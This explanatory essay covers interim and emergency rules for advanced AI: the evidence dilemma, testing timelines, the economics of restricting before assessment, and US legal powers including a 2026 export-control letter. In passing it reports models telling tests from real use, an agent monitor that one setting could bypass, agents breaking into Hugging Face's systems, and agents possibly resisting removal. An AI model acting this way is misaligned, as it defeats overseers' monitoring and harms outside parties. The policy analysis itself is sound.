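# Interim and emergency rules for advanced AI: acting before the risk assessment is complete

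## What it means to regulate first and assess afterwards

Governments sometimes restrict a technology before they have finished studying it, and promise to complete the study while the restriction is in force. With advanced artificial intelligence (AI), they might restrict the release of a new model, a company's own use of that model, or the export of the chips that train and run it. They still owe the companies and the public an analysis, and then a decision on whether to keep the restriction.

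Regulators act first because a full assessment may come too late. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, observed that people often discover a model's capabilities only after training, or even after deployment, when someone may already have misused or stolen the model. Some restrictions also work only in advance. For example, a company cannot recall copies of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) once it has published them.

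Lawmakers have partly worked around this by using a proxy they can know beforehand, the amount of computation a developer uses for training. They often use it to define a *frontier model*, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The proxy is becoming less reliable because developers can now improve a model by using more computation when it answers, which a training threshold does not count.

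### The evidence dilemma

This problem is usually called the "evidence dilemma". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare for governments, defines it roughly as the dilemma policymakers face because AI changes rapidly while evidence about new risks and ways to reduce them comes slowly. Acting on limited evidence may lead to measures that fail or do harm, while waiting for stronger evidence may leave society exposed.

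The earlier version, quoted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), said that early measures "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary". The 2026 edition adds that they may be harmful, and warns of "entrenching ineffective interventions". Entrenchment matters most to anyone drafting a temporary rule, because an entrenched rule remains a burden even after everyone knows it is ineffective or unnecessary. A *lapse clause* is meant to prevent this by ending a rule automatically on a set date or if nobody delivers the assessment.

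Evidence about the risks of advanced AI is slow to arrive, partly because institutions move slowly. Bengio and colleagues note that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while a major law typically takes years. Outsiders also have limited access to the evidence, because developers keep private much of what they know about training problems and internal test results, and run systems in-house that are more capable than any the public can use. Testing has become less reliable too, since models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability can go unnoticed before release. Reports of incidents in actual use would fill part of the gap, but the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which assessed 24 countries, found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for incident reporting.

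Companies have faced the same dilemma. In 2025, several released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. Being unable to rule out a danger is a much lower standard for acting than showing that the danger is real, and a government that acts early will often have to defend the same standard.

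There is disagreement about how much proof regulators should need before they act. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard leads regulators to neglect certain risks systematically. They point to the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when calls for evidence-based policy helped industries delay regulation. They conclude that the first objective of AI regulation should be to help people identify, study and deliberate about risks, which does not justify restrictions in general. Requiring companies to hand over test results fits that objective, but banning the release of a model needs a further argument about the harm the ban would prevent while the risks are still being assessed.

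### Risk assessment and impact assessment

"Assessment" can mean two different analyses, and a government can postpone either one without the other. A *risk assessment* is a structured estimate of the likelihood and severity of harm from an AI system, and it includes tests of the system and its safeguards. An *impact assessment* is an analysis of the costs and benefits of a rule and the alternatives to it. Risk assessment requires access to the model and people who know how to attack it, while impact assessment requires economists, lawyers and data about the affected businesses.

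Suppose a ministry forbids the release of a model for 90 days because it might help an amateur produce a pathogen. The ministry would use a risk assessment to determine whether the model gives that help. It would use an impact assessment to estimate the developer's lost revenue, the research that others could not do without the model, and the chance that a mandatory filter would have worked as well. Neither finding alone would justify the ban. Even if the model is dangerous, the ban may not be worthwhile, since an equally capable model may already be free to download, and a ban that does little harm may still be unnecessary.

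The term "impact assessment" can cause confusion. Bengio and colleagues list it among the methods for analysing the risk of AI systems, and give as an example the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment under the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law. That assessment examines an AI system, so under the definitions used here it is a kind of risk assessment. A government could have many such assessments without having studied the effects of its own rule.

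### The instruments

Early rules take four main forms, which differ in reach and, more importantly, in what brings them to an end.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | When it takes effect | How it ends | What the government usually leaves for later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency order | A named company, or those who handle a named system | At once | On a stated date, or when officials lift it or a court sets it aside | The risk assessment |
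| Interim final rule (United States) | Everyone within its terms | On publication or a date soon after, without a prior proposal | When the agency replaces or withdraws it, or a court sets it aside | Public comment and often the full impact assessment; sometimes the risk assessment too |
| Provisional rule with no end date | Everyone within its terms | On the date in the rule | Only when the authority repeals or replaces it, or a court sets it aside | Either analysis or both, with no deadline |
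| Statute passed without an impact assessment | Everyone within its terms | On the date in the statute | By repeal, by a court ruling, or by a lapse clause if legislators included one | The impact assessment |

The emergency order is the narrowest of these measures. An example is the June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5, a model from the US company Anthropic. Because such an order targets a single system, officials can say fairly exactly which tests would change their minds, and can write those into the order as *rescission criteria*, conditions under which they must lift it. Its weakness is that requirements for impact analysis mostly concern general rules, so an order against one company may never get such an analysis.

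A US agency normally publishes a proposal, takes comments, and only then adopts a regulation. With an interim final rule, it adopts the regulation first and invites comments on a rule that is already binding. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes export controls, used this form for its chip rules of October 2022. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence that public comments bring into US policymaking on AI, describes comments as one of the formal channels through which regulators learn. It also cites the danger of "information capture", in which companies gain control over a decision through the volume and technical complexity of what they submit. An agency that issues an interim final rule drafts it without the evidence from comments. This only delays the danger of capture, because companies will still send their comments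 afterwards. The rule is also legally complete, so it can stay in force for years if the agency never returns to it.

When a provisional rule has no end date, the authority has no deadline for finishing its analysis, so finishing depends only on the authority's intention. China's Interim Measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, are interim by title but contain no expiry date.

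Legislators who pass a statute without an impact assessment may still have good evidence about the risk, and they can order more of it. For example, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. The audits produce information about the companies, but someone would still have to commission a study of what the statute costs or achieves.

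Interest in fast-acting rules extends to voluntary codes. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's code of practice that covers the most advanced models, took nine months to draft. In their closing statement, the experts who led the work asked for regular reviews, for instance every two years, and for a way to make emergency updates that could take effect immediately in "very rare and exceptional cases".

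### What a full risk assessment contains, and how long it takes

Under the EU code, a company that signs up carries out a full assessment at least before it puts a model on the market. It identifies the risks, analyses them, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which covers practice among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes two stages as typical of developers' own frameworks. Internal teams first assess what the model can do, then whether the mitigations are adequate.

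*Threat modelling* determines what the tests should look for. Assessors work out who would attempt a harm, what they lack today, and which step the model would make easier. How long this takes depends a good deal on what work already exists, and under the European Commission's code a company need not repeat the parts of a model's earlier assessments that still hold.

*Capability tests* measure whether the model can do the dangerous thing. Evaluators run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, and try to draw out abilities that a standard test would miss. For this they want a version of the model without its trained refusals, because a refusal is weak evidence about ability. The EU code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but evaluators often get much less time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*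 (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that external evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week.

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, lists other published testing times. It is only a rough guide, because miclchen used an AI model for the research and checked only some of the entries. According to the list, METR, a non-profit evaluator, worked on OpenAI's GPT-5 for three weeks in 2025, and SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, spent eight days on GPT-5.5 in April 2026. For Claude Opus 4.6, in early 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute had three working days and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had a week. Apollo Research, another evaluator, declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant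 time.

Evaluators with four weeks of access can do a different kind of testing from those with one. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues argue that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually have to rely on existing tools and can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, because they lack the time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. A clean result after a week is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. An alarming result is stronger evidence of danger, although they expect longer access to rule out some false alarms too. Longer access also has a drawback, because the developer may change the model so much over 20 days that the evaluators end up having tested a different one.

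*Safeguard tests* check whether refusals, filters and monitors hold against a determined attacker. The main method is red-teaming, where people or automated systems play the attacker. The times miclchen lists include two weeks for a red team that tried to plant hidden instructions in material GPT-5 would read, and at least two to three days of red-teaming within CAISI's one week on Claude Opus 4.5. Results vary with the team, its instructions, its tools and the number of rounds it gets. Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low.

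The newest part is a *review of internal use*, which covers how the developer uses its own models for research and operations. Evaluators cannot see much of this from outside, however good their access to the finished model. Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose that evaluators examine at least how the company monitors its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision), what permissions the agents have, what barriers constrain them, and whether the models pursue the aims their developers intended. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing some of its monitoring systems and found, among other things, that changing a single setting could route an agent's activity around the monitor. METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, later investigated at OpenAI after the company's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts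 AI models. The investigators planned two days on site but needed six, and even then they could not query the model involved.

A wider assessment, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), took longer. It covers internal AI use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during the four weeks from 16 February to 16 March. METR then wrote a private report for each company, waited for the companies to approve what it could disclose, and wrote the public version. METR also expected part of its finding, that rogue agents could not yet make themselves hard to remove, to weaken substantially within months.

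A government that wants both the EU code's 20 business days of testing and a four-week review of internal use would need about a month if the two run at the same time, or about two months if they run one after the other, plus time to write up the results. Most external tests on record have been much shorter.

### The six steps

A government that regulates first has work to do on both sides of the date of adoption.

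1. Officials decide whether to act now or wait for the assessment, weighing what they could still learn against what might happen while they learn it.
2. They find a legal power that allows them to act without the usual preliminaries.
3. They write the order or rule, including its scope and the conditions on which it ends.
4. They set the *assessment window*, the time allowed after adoption for completing the analysis.
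5. While the rule is in force, they gather the evidence that the later decision will need.
6. When the window closes, they keep, change or end the rule.

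## Deciding whether to act before the assessment

Officials who suspect a new model is dangerous can restrict it while the assessment runs or leave it available until the results arrive. Either choice may be a mistake, and the better one depends on how likely the danger is and how much harm each mistake would do.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. A company has just released a model, and a ministry thinks it is dangerous with probability p. If the model is dangerous, it causes an expected $2bn of harm each month it stays available. A restriction stops all of that harm but costs $60m a month in lost benefits. The assessment takes two months and correctly finds whether the model is dangerous. The ministry then restricts the model only if it is dangerous.

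Waiting costs nothing if the model is safe and $4bn if it is dangerous, so its expected cost is p × $4bn. Restricting the model for two months costs $120m either way. The two are equal when p is 120/4,000, or 3%. In general:

*break-even p = monthly cost of the restriction ÷ monthly harm from a dangerous model*

At p = 5%, waiting costs $200m on average and restricting costs $120m, so the ministry should restrict. At 2%, waiting costs $80m and restricting still costs $120m, so it should wait.

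A ministry that follows this rule will often restrict models that turn out to be safe. When p is 5%, 19 out of 20 restricted models turn out to be safe. A later finding that a model was safe therefore does not show that restricting it was a mistake.

The length of the assessment cancels out of the formula because both costs build up month by month, but it still affects how much the ministry loses by choosing wrongly. The months after the assessment also cancel out, but only if the ministry can still undo its first choice and so does the same thing from then on whatever it chose. A late or mistaken assessment is worth less than the one assumed here.

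### Irreversible harm and option value

Suppose instead that the company wants to publish the model's weights, and that the model will be obsolete in a year. Once the weights are out, a restriction achieves nothing, so allowing publication has an expected cost of p × $24bn. Forbidding publication costs $120m during the assessment, plus $600m over the remaining ten months if the model proves dangerous. The break-even probability falls from 3% to about 0.5%.

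The reason is *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open when more information is coming. If p = 2% and the ministry had to decide once for the whole year, it would allow publication, because the expected harm of $480m is less than the $720m cost of a year-long ban. If it instead forbids publication for two months and then decides, the expected cost is $132m ($120m for the two months plus a 2% chance of another $600m). The option is therefore worth $480m − $132m = $348m.

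The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described this value in 1974 in a paper on environmental preservation, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. A government can build on wild land later, but it cannot easily restore the land once it has built there. A planner who relies on today's average estimates and ignores what they might learn later will choose the irreversible action too often.

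Option value does not always favour a restriction. If the company runs the model only on its own computers, the ministry can still withdraw it after two months, so waiting also keeps the choice open and the 3% figure still applies. There is also no option value if the assessment could not change the ministry's mind.

Restrictions can do lasting damage too. In the original example, suppose customers leave for good during the two months, causing a one-off loss of $80m. The ministry would cause this loss anyway if it later found the model dangerous, so it only counts against restricting a safe model. This raises the break-even probability to about 4.9%. Companies may also react to the prospect of new rules. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, cites a study in which patenting on implants fell by 35% after a potential extension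 of product liability law.

### Rules that only partly work

A restriction may stop only half the harm, for instance because users can switch to a similar foreign model. The break-even probability then doubles to 6%. At p = 5%, the ministry would pay $120m for the restriction and still expect $100m of harm. The total of $220m is slightly worse than the $200m expected from waiting.

A weaker rule can be the best choice if it is cheap. Suppose a mandatory filter stops half the harm for $10m a month, and a full restriction stops all of it for $60m. The filter is better than waiting once p is above 1%, and the restriction is better than the filter only once p is above 5%. Between 1% and 5%, the ministry should order the filter, an option it would miss if it only compared a full restriction with waiting.

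### When nobody knows the probability

Experts can disagree widely about p. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites a study of expert and forecaster views on the most extreme risks from AI, in which the 25th and 75th percentile estimates differed by a factor of about 100.

Suppose one adviser tells the ministry that p is 0.1% and another says 10%. If the ministry thinks each is equally likely to be right, it should use the ordinary average, about 5%, and restrict. If it uses the geometric mean, which people often prefer for estimates that differ by orders of magnitude, it gets 1% and waits. The ordinary average is the right one for minimising expected cost, but it depends almost entirely on the higher estimate. If the second adviser instead says 5%, the average is about 2.6% and the ministry should wait.

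Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted by Casper and colleagues, argue that estimating the probability of risk from artificial general intelligence is "not meaningful" because there are no past data to calibrate the predictions. I think they are right that such estimates can't be precise, but the ministry still has to choose, and if it waits, it is acting as though p were below 3%.

The ministry can judge whether p is above or below 3% more easily than it can estimate p, and advisers who disagree about the estimate will sometimes agree on whether it exceeds 3%. If the ministry ignored p and looked only at the worst case, it would compare $4bn with $120m and restrict every model that might conceivably be dangerous, which would be impractical.

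### What formal models find

Economists have studied the same choice with models in which beliefs change over time. Their conclusions differ mostly because they assume different things about how people learn of a danger.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy that can switch, sector by sector, from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster at some unknown date. If it does, some of the sectors that adopted it cannot switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming. A planner should adopt the technology in a sector when

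*extra output now > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck*

Here μ is the current belief that the technology is of the disastrous kind, λ is the rate at which the disaster arrives if the technology is of that kind, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. Because μ falls over time, adoption should be gradual, typically starting slowly and then accelerating.

If η is zero, the right-hand side is zero, and every sector should adopt the technology as soon as it is more productive. Irreversibility is therefore the only reason for caution in the model. In the ministry's example, by contrast, a restriction could be worthwhile even though everything was reversible, because harm continues unnoticed until the assessment ends. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, everyone sees the disaster when it arrives and stops using the technology wherever they can.

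Their most surprising result is that faster improvement can justify slower adoption. They assume that damage grows in proportion to the technology's capabilities, so a faster-improving technology would do more damage after a disaster. Faster growth also makes a short delay matter less relative to the large benefits still to come. The result holds where damage from a disaster would exceed the sector's output, but faster improvement favours faster adoption where the damage would be smaller.

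In one illustration, they set the initial probability of disaster at 20% and the chance of being stuck at 50%. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. They warn that their conclusions depend on the assumptions. A ministry also cannot use a model that works in decades to decide whether to issue a 90-day order. The model does give some support to temporary restrictions. In the model, companies that bear only part of the damage adopt too early, and a government can improve on this by forbidding the most harmful uses until a set date.

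Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans shows that this assumption matters a great deal. In his two-period model, people can discover harm only by using the technology, and wider use makes discovery more likely.

Suppose a technology gives a benefit of 1 in each period, would do damage of 4 if harmful, and has a 30% chance of being harmful. Using it fully in the first period has an expected value of −0.2. But full use reveals whether it is harmful, and if people can then stop, the second period has an expected value of +0.7 (a 70% chance of a benefit of 1). The total is +0.5, ignoring discounting, so it is worth accepting an expected loss at first to learn whether the technology is harmful.

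The table gives Gans's results for the first period, compared with a world in which nobody learns anything.

| How people learn about harm | If they can reverse adoption | If they cannot reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Adopt faster | Adopt more slowly if the technology looks worthwhile at the outset; otherwise faster, or no change |
| By studying it in a laboratory | No change | Adopt more slowly if it looks worthwhile at the outset; otherwise no change |

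The right row for an AI model depends on the danger. Evaluators can test in advance whether a model helps an amateur produce a pathogen, so a ban on release need not deprive them of much evidence. But they cannot find out in a laboratory how a chatbot will change the way students learn over several years. Gans notes that laboratory study works best when the thing studied behaves the same way in the market, which is less likely where people adapt their behaviour to it. A ministry that bans release because of this second kind of danger may learn very little about it while the ban is in force.

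Koh and Sanguanmoo study a different problem, in which the developer learns about the danger privately and the regulator does not know what the developer will learn. They look for the policy with the best guaranteed result across every way the developer might learn. That policy is a fixed fee for taking part in risky research, with a hard limit on how far the research can go. Below the limit, the developer pays nothing extra for continuing, so it stays free to stop if it learns bad news. At the limit, it must stop even if it believes continuing is safe.

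The hard limit protects against a developer that is just optimistic enough to continue when the regulator, with the same information, would stop. A tax that rises steadily with the amount of research does not, and its results can be arbitrarily bad in the worst case. The main assumptions behind this conclusion are that nobody can undo research and that the developer always prefers at least as much development as the regulator does. The policy still requires p, because the regulator and developer begin with the same estimate of the danger.

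In *Technology Speed Limits*, the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) later allowed for learning both through use and through the passage of time. They find that an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on the scale of the technology that the regulator adjusts as it learns, gives the best guarantee. When there are finitely many possible scales, it is also the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would still want to follow later. This matters for a temporary rule because officials who promise to lift it may have no way to bind their successors.

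In this model, the cap changes only when the regulator itself learns something, so a regulator that imposed a cap and never carried out the assessment would have no reason to change it. The same paper also mentions a benefit of delay that the ministry's example leaves out, which is that people can use the time to develop safeguards as well as study the danger.

### The dispute over evidence

*A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) argues that "highly committal policy" needs a high standard of evidence about the risks. It warns that significant legislation may do more harm than good if lawmakers do not clearly understand the risks it addresses. It still recommends research into those risks and more transparency from developers.

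Critics worry that the standard will be used to justify delay anyway. During the debate over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, the AI policy publication Transformer observed that many people calling for evidence-based policy also doubted that AI could pose catastrophic risks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and said that California's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science".

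Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is biased, so waiting for more of it may not help. Companies choose what to disclose. For example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, and the company never published a report on what went wrong. A good safety record can also mislead, as the space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth launch. Casper and colleagues also object that five of the seventeen people who wrote the 2024 article had commercial ties that it did not disclose. The article later added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations. These ties are a reason to read the argument carefully, but they do not make it wrong.

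The two sides are closer on bans than this exchange suggests. Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive regulation*, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from *process regulation*, which limits how they do it. They accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because requiring developers to register models, commission outside risk assessments and report incidents would produce the missing evidence.

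One objection is that such duties would burden developers and lead to heavier regulation later. Casper and colleagues answer that leading developers have already promised to do the most demanding parts, and that heavier rules would follow only if the new information persuaded policymakers.

Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, now say that policy should help to generate evidence as well as follow it, and that disagreement among experts can prompt policymakers to speed up that work. An interview about the article, Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, adds that governments can help scientists reach a consensus, including on what remains uncertain. Both sides therefore want governments to obtain evidence, but they still disagree about imposing restrictions before it arrives.

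In the ministry's example, a 3% chance of danger is enough to justify the restriction because the harm would be so much larger than the cost, even though 3% would not meet a high evidentiary standard. A single high standard for all committal policies would ignore this difference between harm and cost. But a restriction that cost $1bn a month would need a 50% chance of danger to be justified, which is close to what supporters of a high standard seem to have in mind.

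A better argument for a high standard is that early mistakes last. Suppose there is a one-in-three chance that the ministry keeps the restriction on a safe model for ten months longer than it should, because nobody gets round to lifting it. This adds an expected $200m to the cost of restricting a safe model, and the break-even probability rises from 3% to about 7.6%. At p = 5%, the ministry should then wait, where it would otherwise have restricted the model. A reliable lapse clause that removed the risk of overrun would return the break-even probability to 3%.

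Waiting can entrench mistakes too. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of schools, which may be unable to stop using language models even after the harm to learning becomes clear. I find the risk of entrenchment a persuasive argument against restrictions with no end date, but a much weaker one against a short order that expires automatically.

### If-then commitments

An *if-then commitment* specifies in advance which finding will trigger a restriction or an extra safeguard. For example, a developer might commit that if a model helps novices with a specified step in making a biological weapon, the developer will not release it until certain safeguards pass a test. This is a middle course because the developer must test from the beginning, but the restriction applies only once the evidence appears.

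A *frontier safety policy* is a developer's statement of how it will test for dangerous capabilities, what results count as crossing a threshold, and what it will do at each threshold. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) describe how companies and governments use these policies and recommend that Chinese regulators require them, along with evaluations of catastrophic risk.

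A voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI sorts risks into three tiers. A model that approaches a "yellow line" gets stronger protection and more oversight, and one that crosses a "red line" can face restrictions on further development or release. The EU code calls for developers to define at least one tier of capability that no current model has reached, and to estimate when they might pass their highest tier. Officials can use those estimates to prepare a response in advance. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework of this kind and follow it.

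If the parties set the threshold before the test, nobody yet knows which company the restriction will affect, so they have less reason to favour a particular result. In the ministry's example, they would agree on a test result strong enough to put p above 3%, and the ministry would restrict any model that produced it. They could agree on a lower threshold for models whose weights the developer intends to publish. The World Internet Conference similarly recommends setting capability thresholds in advance where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse.

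If-then commitments do not settle the dispute over evidence, because the parties still have to agree on the threshold. Under SB 53 the developer writes its own framework, so it may choose a threshold that its models are unlikely to reach soon. A commitment also covers only the dangers that someone anticipated, and it fails if the test misses the capability. A government that relies on these commitments still needs a way to act on dangers that no threshold covers.

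## Finding a legal power to act early

Officials who want to restrict an AI model before its risk assessment is complete need a law that gives them authority over the subject, such as a statute on exports or personal data. They also need permission to skip the usual steps, such as public comment and a study of costs. An emergency exception gives only this permission, so it does not help an agency that has no authority over AI models. Most of the available laws were not written with AI models in mind and often fit them poorly.

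### United States: exceptions to notice and comment

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, the general US law on how federal agencies make rules, normally requires an agency to propose a rule, take comments, and wait 30 days after publishing the final rule before enforcing it. Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025) explains that an agency can skip the proposal and comments if it has "good cause". An earlier edition, Congressional Research Service (2016), notes that Congress can also expressly exempt an agency in a separate statute, and that the requirements do not apply to rules about military or foreign affairs functions.

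To skip the usual procedure for good cause, an agency must find that following it would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The U.S. Code requires the agency to include this finding and brief reasons in the rule.

- The procedure is *impracticable* when the delay would defeat the purpose of the rule.
- It is *unnecessary* when the change is trivial, which a restriction on a frontier model would not be.
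- It is *contrary to the public interest* when advance notice would itself cause harm. If an agency proposed to ban the publication of a model's weights and allowed 60 days for comment, for example, the developer could publish them in the meantime.

The agency can act before it finishes a risk assessment, but it needs evidence of urgency. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), the federal appeals court in Washington accepted rules that the government had issued without notice after the attacks of September 2001. The rules covered revoking the certificates of pilots whom security officials considered a threat. In *Sorenson Communications v. FCC* (2014), the same court rejected the communications regulator's claim that a fund for captioned telephone services might run out, because the regulator had made no findings to support it. An agency that restricts an AI model should therefore cite a specific test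 result, since a court would probably reject a general warning about AI.

Courts are also less sympathetic when an agency caused the urgency by waiting. The Congressional Research Service notes that federal courts have analysed good cause differently, causing confusion about what qualifies. A court that rejects the agency's reasons can set the rule aside or leave it in force while the agency follows the proper procedure.

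An agency with good cause to skip the proposal and public comments can also skip some of the impact assessment. The Regulatory Flexibility Act requires agencies to analyse a rule's effects on small businesses only if they had to publish a proposal.

The foreign-affairs exception does not require a finding of urgency. In *Yassini v. Crosland* (1980), a federal appeals court accepted both exceptions for an immigration directive about Iranians during the hostage crisis. But the court warned against extending the foreign-affairs exception to immigration generally and expected the government to show that public rulemaking would have clearly undesirable international consequences.

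The State Department now reads the exception much more broadly. According to NAFSA, an association for international education, Secretary of State Marco Rubio determined in March 2025 that all federal efforts on border control, immigration and cross-border transactions fall under it. "Cross-border transactions" could include a foreign customer's use of an American model. A court need not accept this reading, and it would not help with a domestic rule, such as a duty to test models before releasing them to Americans.

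### Executive Order 12866

Most impact assessment of US regulations is required by Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993. Agencies must send significant rules to a White House office for review. If a rule will affect the economy by $100m or more a year, they must also assess its costs, benefits and alternatives. In an emergency, an agency must notify the office as soon as possible, but it needs to complete the analysis only "to the extent practicable". The emergency clause sets no deadline for finishing the rest.

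President Trump kept the 1993 order and its emergency clause. In January 2025 he revoked President Biden's amendments, which had raised the threshold to $200m, and the next month he extended the review to independent regulatory agencies.

The order applies only to rules of general application, not to instructions to a single company. It exempts most foreign-affairs rules, but not rules on the export of non-military goods. An export rule on AI chips can therefore be exempt from public comment and still need a cost-benefit analysis, unless the agency uses the emergency clause. Nobody can sue to enforce the order, so it is mostly up to the agency and the White House to resolve a missing analysis.

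### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gives the Commerce Department authority over exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. It also exempts the department from the rulemaking requirements of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can therefore issue a binding export rule without a proposal, a comment period or a finding of urgency, although it must explain amendments to its export regulations to two committees of Congress in advance.

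The exemption also covers the APA's provisions on judicial review. A company can still argue that an export rule is unconstitutional or clearly exceeds the statute, but it cannot argue, as challengers usually do, that the agency acted arbitrarily on the evidence before it. That argument would matter most where the agency had postponed its risk assessment.

Under the export regulations, BIS can act faster still against a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, which requires the company to have a licence for certain exports. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that the requirement binds immediately. It is not formally a ban, but BIS decides whether to grant the licence.

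According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce has fairly regularly sent these letters to US exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, normally to require licences for sales to particular Chinese customers that might be involved in work on weapons of mass destruction. The government does not publish the letters, which often come before a broader public rule. For example, BIS wrote to the chip designer Nvidia in August 2022, about six weeks before it issued its chip rules.

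### Why export control became the route for AI

BIS already controlled exports of the chips that AI developers use, and it had briefly put model weights on its control list through the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop that rule. No other agency had a comparable power, because Congress had not passed a law letting officials order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model. BIS could send an export letter quickly and confidentially, without having to publish its evidence.

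On 12 June 2026, Commerce used such a letter to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it withdrew both models worldwide. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known US use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model. Just Security considers the order's breadth unprecedented, although the type of letter was familiar.

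Officials have since said they may do this again. In The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and vice-chair of the president's Super Intelligence Task Force, promised to use export controls and other executive tools against uncooperative companies. He regards existing law as "more than sufficient" for AI companies, according to Infobae's *El Pentágono dará a conocer qué leyes rigen a los laboratorios* (2026). In Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*, he said on 4 November that the task force would publish the applicable laws within a week or two. He warned that otherwise "535 legislators", meaning Congress, might write a regulation that "could kill the industry".

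### Is access to a hosted model an export?

The main objection to the June letter is that nothing counts as an export under the ECRA when people use a frontier model over the internet, as most do. Their prompts go to the developer's computers and the answers come back, but the weights stay where they are.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Commerce needed two parts of export law because its letter covered foreign nationals everywhere. One part covers sending a controlled item abroad. The other covers a "deemed export", the release of technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. But BIS explained in 2016 that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology itself. A Fable user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code, and BIS has traditionally treated cloud computing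 as a service outside its regulations.

The government could reply that users can extract some of the technology through *distillation*, which means training another model on a model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has often complained that Chinese developers do this. The Harvard Law Review essay answers with an analogy from ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and computers run a translated version called object code. People can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, so it would be odd to treat the possibility of distillation more strictly.

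Rozenshtein considers another theory, in which the exports are the model's answers. The regulations define technology as information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, and some answers might qualify, such as instructions for a controlled hacking tool. This theory better fits the danger that worried the government. But the Harvard Law Review essay notes that the letter restricted the models themselves and did not identify a controlled item that their answers would help build. On this theory, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to block the dangerous answers, because otherwise a ban on all access would go too far.

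A model's weights are the part that most clearly counts as technology. A control on them would stop a developer from sending a copy abroad but would not affect ordinary users of a hosted model. It would affect foreign employees who work directly with the weights, and Rozenshtein points out that these employees may include researchers needed to fix the problem.

The provisions cited in the letter also fit it poorly. One concerns military-intelligence uses and users in specific countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, whereas the letter applied to foreign nationals of every country. The other, a section of the ECRA, permits "interim controls" on emerging technology that is essential to national security and that the government has identified through a process that includes public comment. If Commerce skipped that process for these two models, challengers have another argument.

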